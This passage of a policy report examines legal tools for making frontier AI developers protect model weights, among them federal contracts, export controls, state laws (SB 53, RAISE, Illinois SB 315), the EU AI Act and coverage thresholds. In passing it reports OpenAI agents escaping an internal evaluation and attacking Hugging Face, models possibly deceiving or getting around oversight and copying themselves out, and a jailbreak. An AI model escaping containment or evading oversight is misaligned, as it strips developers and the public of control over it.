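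Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With every member voting, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives, at least 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than the Democrats will have. Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation, so a strict statute probably needs either considerable Republican support or a change in his position.

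### Contract terms

The government can also require security measures from companies that do business with it. Defense contracts already include cybersecurity requirements for contractors that handle certain sensitive information. Companies that hold classified information must follow the National Industrial Security Program. Federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services authorized under a program called FedRAMP. Companies don't have to seek this work, but the requirements bind those that do it, and a company that breaks them can lose its contract, clearance or authorization.

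Mitch and colleagues propose extending FedRAMP to AI developers, with stricter requirements where the data is more sensitive or a failure could have a greater impact. The administration could make this change itself, so it could happen faster than legislation. It would still have to write standards and find assessors, and FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with the growing number of cloud providers seeking authorization. The delays led some agencies to use uncertified services. An agency that badly wants a particular model may do the same, so it can't be relied on to enforce rules against its own supplier.

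The simplest way for a developer to avoid the requirements is to turn down the government's business, and whether it would do so depends on how much that business is worth. In the earlier worked example, moving from the company's preferred level of security to the best level for society would leave the company $147 million a year worse off, even after counting the losses it avoided. If it made a profit of 30 cents on each dollar of federal sales, it would need about $490 million of such sales a year to make the stricter terms worthwhile. A developer with only $100 million a year would turn down the business, and the government would lose a supplier without making anyone safer.

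A less obvious way for a developer to avoid the requirements is to secure only the copy of the model that the government uses. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies could use several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, through government-approved cloud services. The developers did not have to apply the full set of federal security controls to their own development systems. If the government's cloud was well guarded, a spy could try to steal the same weights from the developer's research servers. To give the public much protection against theft, a contract would also have to cover those servers and the staff with access to them.

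Contract terms that broad could protect many people outside the government, because the developer would be guarding the same weights that serve its private customers. But they could not bind a reckless competitor that had no federal business, and they would weaken if a later administration changed the purchasing rules.

Congress could make such terms more durable by putting them in the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and often carries unrelated measures. But Lau and colleagues describe a push in late 2026 to add AI measures to the fiscal 2027 act that focused on restricting chip exports to China. Export restrictions do not require American developers to guard their models.

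### Export licenses

The Commerce Department can require a license under existing export-control law before a company sends controlled technology abroad. Giving a foreign national access to such technology inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce could attach security conditions to the license, such as limits on who can access a model's weights. A license requirement could affect AI developers more than losing a federal contract, because they sell worldwide and employ many foreign researchers.

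The Commerce Department appears to have already used these powers on frontier models. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said in July 2026 that the department had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. If so, the government could act against a specific developer without a new law. But restricting who may use a model doesn't require the developer to protect it, so a company could comply by turning away foreign customers while leaving its research servers poorly guarded.

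Export controls also fit the problem badly. They regulate transfers that a company chooses to make, not theft. A developer could reduce its exposure to them by keeping a model in the United States and allowing only American staff to access it, although this would be expensive for a company that depends on foreign customers and researchers. License conditions might also differ between companies, so a developer could not be sure that its competitors faced the same requirements.

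The FRONTIER Act would narrow this route. It would make its emergency orders, which could suspend a dangerous model, the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge an export restriction based substantially on that risk. Commerce could still impose license conditions for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military.

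### Foreign-investment reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews certain foreign investments for national security risks. It can approve an investment on condition that the company accepts security terms. For example, it may require the company to keep the investor's staff away from sensitive systems and to pay for an outside monitor who reports to the government. The company accepts these terms to complete the deal, and they remain binding afterwards.

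An AI developer raising billions of dollars from a foreign fund might accept many security requirements in return for the government's approval of the investment. The agreement could be detailed, because the government would be negotiating with one company about that company's systems. It could also take effect within months.

However, the committee can start this process only with a developer that has a reviewable foreign deal. A company with enough American investors could avoid the process altogether, and some foreign investors could take a stake too limited to trigger a review. The terms must also address the risk created by the investment. They might stop a foreign shareholder from seeing the weights, but it would be hard to justify using them to require defenses against an unrelated criminal gang or containment of the company's own AI agents.

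### Voluntary measures

The administration has so far preferred voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a framework under which companies can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Any company can decline to take part, even if its model looks especially dangerous. Early access may help officials prepare for a model's capabilities, but it doesn't let them require the company to protect its weights.

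The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, an agreement between Trump and several leading AI companies, is also voluntary. It describes layers of control over advanced AI, but companies could ignore them without breaking the law. Congress could make the accord binding by turning its terms into legal duties, or the government could write them into contracts that it was prepared to cancel for violations.

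Government guidance could also become binding through regulations or contracts. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would direct the NSA to write a playbook for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). FedScoop reported that the playbook would cover supply chain weaknesses and measures to protect model weights. Developers could ignore the playbook on its own, but if compliance were required, auditors could check developers against it and the government could act on violations.

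An executive order could go further than the one from June. The National Industrial Security Program, established by a 1993 executive order, binds companies through the agreements they sign to handle classified information. A president could use the same method to require stronger security and outside audits from developers that want federal work, without waiting for Congress. Companies could still avoid the requirements by refusing the work, and the next president could revoke the order.

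## What state laws and EU law already require

While Congress has debated, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that apply to the largest frontier developers. Each law includes a security duty, but the kind of duty varies. A law can require a company to publish a security policy and follow it, or to reach a certain level of protection. Under the first kind of law, a company that promises to limit access to its model weights to 40 people complies by keeping that promise, even if adequate security would require a lower limit.

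The state laws require developers to publish a policy and follow it, while EU law requires a level of protection that the AI Act itself describes only as "adequate".

| Law | Security duty | Must an outsider check? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a policy on protecting unreleased weights | No | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | No | January 1, 2027 |
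| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California's | Yes, every year | January 1, 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No general duty | August 2, 2025 (Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026) |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to publish, and comply with, a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the act, one of the ten is the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover theft and sabotage by both staff and outsiders, but it doesn't have to cover the theft of training methods. The act comes closest to requiring containment in another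 of the ten subjects, the risk from a company's internal use of its own models, which includes the risk that models get around oversight.

A developer could satisfy the California act's requirement to describe its security approach by writing that it protects its weights with passwords and a locked door. The state attorney general could sue if the company left the door unlocked, but not because the protections it described were too weak. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act's treatment of security as only partial, because the act doesn't specify a threat model (the attackers a company must be able to stop) or require companies to test their defenses with simulated attacks.

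California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before training a model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have required audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final act has no audit requirement. In 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that deal with standards for AI auditors and their registration.

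Without audits, the state has to learn of violations in other ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) lists media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Whistleblowers may be more useful than the list suggests, because SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and some of them would be well placed to know about a forgotten backup of the weights. But unlike an auditor, who is paid to look for problems, an employee has to notice the problem and be willing to report it.

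Incident reports would be of limited help. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model, the company would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt, and perhaps not even then, because it might be impossible to trace the injury to the stolen copy. A loss of control over a model also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face was a break-in to computer systems, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls. The deception would also have had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

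### New York's RAISE Act

An amendment brought the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Act's security clause now matches California's word for word, but the Act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A sentence about passwords and a locked door would probably not meet that requirement, although a detailed account of weak security still could.

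In New York, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The state defines an incident the same way California does, so it would receive reports of the same small set of events, but sooner. The definition does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

New York does not require an audit either, but it creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. Large developers pay the office's costs, and each must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The office can also make rules, which it could use to explain how much detail a security policy needs, making violations easier to prove. A rule setting a minimum level of security would be harder to defend in court, because the act only requires developers to describe and follow their own practices.

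### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. Its security clause is again the same as California's.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict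 copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

An Illinois audit would catch a company that promised to limit access to 40 people and let in 300. It would do little about a company that promised only "appropriate" limits, and the prospect of an audit gives companies a reason to make vague promises. New York's law may help, because a developer covered by both laws will probably publish a single framework. If New York enforces its requirement for detail, Illinois auditors will have specific promises to check.

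Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions where it safely can. The attorney general and the state emergency management agency can request the report, but under the engrossed text the same redactions apply to them. If the auditor found an unprotected copy of the weights, the company would have a good reason to redact that finding, and the officials who could act on it might never see it.

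The audit also covers only one section of the act, which deals with frameworks and public statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported everything it should have. This seems like a significant omission, since outsiders discovered some of the activity of OpenAI's agents before the company disclosed it.

### The EU's AI Act

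The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike the American state laws, Article 55 requires companies to achieve a result, so a company that faithfully followed a weak security policy could still violate it.

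The act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, mention model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorized access. They also mention protecting algorithms, not just weights, so the duty can extend to the training methods that the state laws leave out. But the act doesn't specify which attackers a company must withstand. "Adequate" could mean safe from ordinary criminals or from a major intelligence service, and the two cost very different amounts.

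The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The act doesn't require an annual independent audit. Providers must evaluate their models and test them with simulated attacks, but these tests mostly concern what a model can do.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, written by independent experts, that makes the word "adequate" more specific. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't list state attackers, so whether the goal must cover them depends on whether the developer expects them, which is open to argument. A company whose models are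 obvious targets for foreign intelligence services would find it hard to claim that it expects no attack from them.

The requirement to consider insiders also limits the kind of change that Anthropic made in May 2025, when it stopped covering sophisticated insiders in one of its security standards. A signatory can't drop insiders from its goal altogether, but it can probably still decide how skilled an insider it will prepare for.

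The Code then lists measures to meet the goal:

- Developers should keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, which would expose the forgotten backup in the earlier example.
- They should encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and restrict who can enter the buildings that house them.
- They should limit which people and programs can reach the weights, and review that access regularly.
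- They should check the backgrounds of staff with access to weights, and inspect training data for signs of tampering.
- They should run models inside isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase the measures in as its models become more capable. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

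The Code includes independent reviews of security in some circumstances, and it generally expects independent evaluators to test the models. But it has no equivalent of Illinois's annual audit, which includes a signed opinion on whether the company complied. Signatories instead report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give it an unredacted copy of their framework. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been injured.

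### What signing changes

Article 55 imposes the security duty on every covered provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how a provider can prove that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code until formal European standards are available. A provider that hasn't signed can choose its own methods, but it must show the Commission that they achieve an adequate level of protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

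A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically violate the act. The company could argue that it was secure in some other way, but it would lose its simplest defense. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now fine providers that fail to meet them, demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to fix a violation.

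The power to demand information is probably the most useful one for security. The Commission could ask for the register of stored weights, the list of people with access and the results of the latest penetration test, and it can fine a company that gives misleading answers. This comes closer to an audit than anything in the California or New York laws, but the company still selects and prepares the documents, and an official can't tell from the register whether a copy has been left out.

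The power to evaluate models is less suited to the task. Article 92 describes access to the model, including its source code, through software interfaces or other technical means, but doesn't mention inspecting a company's offices or data centers. The Commission has been enforcing the rules for only four months, which is too little time for decisions and court cases to establish what "adequate" requires.

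### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Governments know too little to write good detailed rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

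The act is weaker on checking compliance than on setting requirements. Ziosi and the other contributors say that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how detailed frameworks must be as something the state still has to decide. All three problems appear in the act, which requires no audit, excludes most thefts from incident reports and lets companies describe their security in general terms. Official figures will not help much soon either, because the state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 1, 2027.

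The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favorable to this approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing detailed controls into a statute. Public frameworks are also valuable because outsiders can compare versions, as they could when Anthropic changed its security standard.

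Transparency works less well for security than for most other subjects. A company can publish the results of a dangerous-capability test for other researchers to criticize, but it can't safely publish a map of its network. SB 53 allows companies to redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity, which leaves readers with general promises, the hardest kind to check. The case for audits is therefore strongest for security, because someone the public trusts has to examine the evidence on its behalf.

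### What federal preemption would displace

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws, but several attempts to do so have failed so far. The Senate rejected one in 2025 by 99 votes to 1, and supporters withdrew another from the annual defense bill after public opposition, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, according to Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. States have kept passing AI laws, with 109 enacted by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier.

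The draft bill Obernolte and Trahan released in June would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that the bill would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the bill's requirements closely track those laws.

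On paper, security requirements would weaken only slightly, because the FRONTIER Act, which now contains the draft's safety rules, has nearly the same clause about protecting weights. The Act would also add a federal minimum standard and yearly audits, neither of which California or New York has.

The timing is more worrying. If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027 and preemption took effect immediately, the California and New York duties would end a year before the federal duties replacing them began. Federal audits would start only two months later than those in Illinois, so most of the loss would be the year without an enforceable framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until the corresponding federal duty begins. The sponsors also divided the draft into separate bills, which creates a risk that Congress could in principle pass the preemption without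 the safety rules.

### One national rule or a state floor

Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot sensibly build one model under fifty sets of rules. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* points out that Congress has preempted state rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. It also cites Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who asked Congress to override the AI law his own state had passed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

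So far, state requirements for frontier AI security mostly do not conflict. Commonplace counts 276 AI-related state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, of which only 33 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Three states now have frontier safety laws, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions and requirements as nearly identical. A developer can comply with all three by writing a detailed framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring one auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have already created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

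Even OpenAI has accepted much of this standard. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's June proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that already has to meet these requirements benefits if its competitors everywhere must meet them too, and if it knows that the next state will not make them stricter.

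Security, expertise and representation are better arguments for a single national rule than the present compliance costs. If ten states each required their own security audit, ten teams of outsiders would need to study the developer's defenses, and spies could target each team. Federal agencies also know more about foreign intelligence services than a state emergency office does. Voters in Texas have no say when Illinois effectively sets the rule for the whole country.

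But states have been quicker to improve their rules. Illinois required audits less than a year after California passed SB 53 without them. A federal ceiling that copied SB 53 would have prevented Illinois from doing this, and Congress might have taken years to add audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

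*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal floor as a compromise. A developer that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, but states could still demand more. The blueprint would allow narrow preemption in areas such as testing for catastrophic risk and accrediting evaluators, and only if the federal system met minimum conditions.

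Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent or stricter independent audits. This would spare companies a second audit while still requiring one. Companies would still face uncertainty, because another state could add a stricter rule. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would allow the same uncertainty, because it would leave stricter state laws in place.

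## Which developers and models would be covered

A coverage rule has to pick out a few companies without naming them. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four measures: the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, its spending on AI, and what its models can do. Most laws and bills combine two or three, because each misses some dangerous developers.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to AGORA's copy of the act. A developer with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, after about 29 days of continuous training, and 10^26 after about 290 days.

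Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls New York's and Illinois's definitions "materially identical" to California's. The FRONTIER Act also uses the 10^26 threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier federal bill uses it too and would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it.

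Mitch and colleagues suggest three risk tiers for their strictest regulatory model: high above 10^26 operations, medium from 10^23 to 10^26, and low below 10^23. Security duties increase with each tier. These thresholds are illustrative, and a board appointed by the president would set the actual ones. The lowest tier has no minimum, so as written, a university group might have to register a modest general-purpose model.

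Compute is a popular measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because using a lot of it requires expensive hardware. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk. A company can plan a training run to end just under the threshold, and a little extra training can change what a finished model can do. California counts this extra training, but that may not be enough to cover the model. A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations would stay below the threshold after another 2 × 10^24, or about 2% more, even if the extra training taught it to break into networks.

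Better methods also make the computing threshold less effective over time. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about 27 months. Meanwhile, more companies will cross the threshold as they build larger clusters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

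A regulator might therefore have good reasons to raise or lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. If a new method made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the department would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

### Revenue and spending

In California, New York and Illinois, the duty to publish and follow a security policy applies only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the rule by moving its research into a small subsidiary. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train the world's most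 capable model without having to publish a security policy under California's law, SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

A spending test would cover this start-up if it spent enough. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would still exempt the start-up, because the bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. "Very large" developers, which would also need a verification organization,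 are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

The two $1 billion tests differ. The bill counts spending over three years, so a company that averaged about $333 million a year would meet its threshold. Neither test would cover a company that has found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

### Three invented developers

Suppose a large laboratory trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and each year it earns $20 billion and spends $15 billion on AI development.

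A small firm has distilled a strong model by training a smaller model on its answers. The firm used only 2 × 10^24 operations, and it earns $30 million a year and spends $40 million. But its model is nearly as good as the original at finding software flaws.

A cloud company earns $8 billion a year from its data centers. It stores the laboratory's weights but does not train any models itself.

| Rule | Large laboratory | Small distiller | Cloud company |
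|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 operations | Yes | Only if the Commission designates its model | No |
| FRONTIER Act: over 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Yes, as "very large" | No | No |
| Anthropic's proposal: very large models, plus revenue or spending | Yes | No | No |
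| Mitch and colleagues' tiers | Yes, high risk | Yes, medium risk | No |
| Executive Order 14409: classified cyber benchmark | Probably | Possibly | No |

The EU entry for the distiller is conditional because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as those above it. None of the rules covers the cloud company, although a thief could steal the laboratory's best model from the cloud company's servers.

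Moving abroad would do little to exempt a developer from the state laws. Crowell & Moring note that these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the states that passed them.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

A capability test measures the danger more directly than compute or money does. Executive Order 14409, which created the government's voluntary testing program, uses one. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.

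Developers can refuse to give the government early access to their models but cannot opt out of the assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they may never learn the result, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all".

The benchmark would be a poor trigger for security duties if the government used it alone. It tests only cyber skills, so it could miss a model that was bad at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. Nobody can test a model until it has weights that someone could steal, and a developer that learned near the end of training that it needed a more secure data center could not build one in time. Test results can also be unclear, as Anthropic found when it tried to determine whether its own models had crossed danger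 thresholds.

### Can a developer tell whether it is covered?

The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer that knows its training compute still cannot check whether its model meets an unpublished threshold.

Five Democratic senators complained about this kind of uncertainty in an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Their main example was the Commerce Department's June 12 order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.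 The department did not fully lift the restrictions until June 30.

The senators argued that customers who fear such interruptions may switch to Chinese models. They asked what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is a national security risk, and how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The June order used export controls rather than the NSA's benchmark, but in both cases developers cannot prepare because they have not seen the standard.

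By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). A group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework but accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors because they do not depend on developers' money.

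The main argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* makes this point, but adds that smaller companies may find it harder to tell when the framework applies to them.

The argument justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the whole threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that covered any model able to break into a defended corporate network without help. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government published limits such as the bit length of encryption but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. This would suit security duties well, because a public compute threshold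 would give the large laboratory time to build secure facilities, and the classified tests could extend coverage to a model like the distiller's.

California may also make coverage easier to predict. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does.

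### Models used only inside the company

A rule that applied only after a model was released would miss some of the most serious risks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, escaped during an internal evaluation.

The state laws apply earlier. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must also submit to the state, every three months by default, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

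The definitions still leave a gap during training. The security clause covers the weights of a frontier model, which the act defines as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, the clause would not protect a model planned for 3 × 10^26 operations during the first third of its training, even though a thief could take the unfinished weights and continue training them. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting the weights from the first day of training.

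Executive Order 14409 is less suited to internal models because it sets the government's access period by the date when the developer plans to share the model with trusted partners, and a model the developer never shares has no such date. The NSA may want more access than the order provides. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

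### Open-weight releases

Guarding a developer's copy of a model against theft is pointless once anyone can download the model. The state laws therefore protect only "unreleased" weights, and the federal FRONTIER Act only "nonpublic" ones. The federal wording is clearer for a model that customers can use through a website but cannot download, because the company has in one sense released the model but its weights are not public.

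A company that publishes a model's weights should remain covered afterward, because it may be training a better model and its methods may still be secret. It also needs to protect the weights until it publishes them, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that would reach everyone who downloads them.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so any check of the model has to happen beforehand. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights is one of the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Campus Technology reports that the White House framework excludes open models. If a plan to publish the weights were enough to qualify for that exclusion, a developer could avoid testing the models whose flaws would be hardest to correct.

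### Data centers and contractors

The cloud company in the table is not covered because the rules apply to whoever trains a model. The developer is still partly responsible for its suppliers. California's security clause refers to "external parties", and the EU's duty includes the model's physical infrastructure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, auditors must assess the developer's internal controls, including those for its contractors.

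A developer can pass its duties on through contracts, but this depends on its bargaining power. The large laboratory could insist on inspecting the cloud company's data center, while a smaller customer might have to accept the standard terms. The operator of a data center with a hundred customers might also refuse to let in a hundred sets of auditors, partly because each visit would create a security risk. Regulating the largest hosts directly would solve this, since one inspection could serve every developer that used the building. FedRAMP already assesses cloud providers in this way for federal agencies.

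Outside testers also need attention, because an agent can escape from their servers as easily as from the developer's. In October, three federal agencies published guidance mainly for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance is voluntary, but it applies to testing firms that the state laws leave out.

### Companies or models

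Security duties mostly fit companies better than individual models. A developer's models usually share networks, staff and buildings, and an intruder with an administrator's password can reach all of them, whatever their training compute. Training methods are also not specific to any one model. It therefore makes sense to cover a company once it develops one powerful model, and to require it to protect all its important assets.

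The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use a model to identify which companies they cover, but their clauses on weights apply only to models above the compute threshold. A covered company could leave a specialized hacking model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations on an ordinary server without violating those clauses.

Covering the whole company works less well when its models differ greatly. Guarding a spam filter as closely as the company's best model would waste money, and Mitch and colleagues warn that excessive burdens can lead to superficial compliance. A basic standard for the whole company, with stricter controls for its most dangerous models, would avoid much of this problem.

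Rules based on who trained a model can also fail to cover those who later acquire its weights. If the laboratory went bankrupt and the cloud company bought its best model, the cloud company would own a frontier model without being a frontier developer under California's definition.

Agents make it even harder to decide who should be covered, because a business can combine models from several developers and connect them to its own tools and data. De Mooy argues that whoever assembles and deploys the system should be accountable for it, along with whoever trained the models. A bank that let another company's agents make payments would then have duties of its own, even if it had never trained a model.

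## What the security requirements would demand

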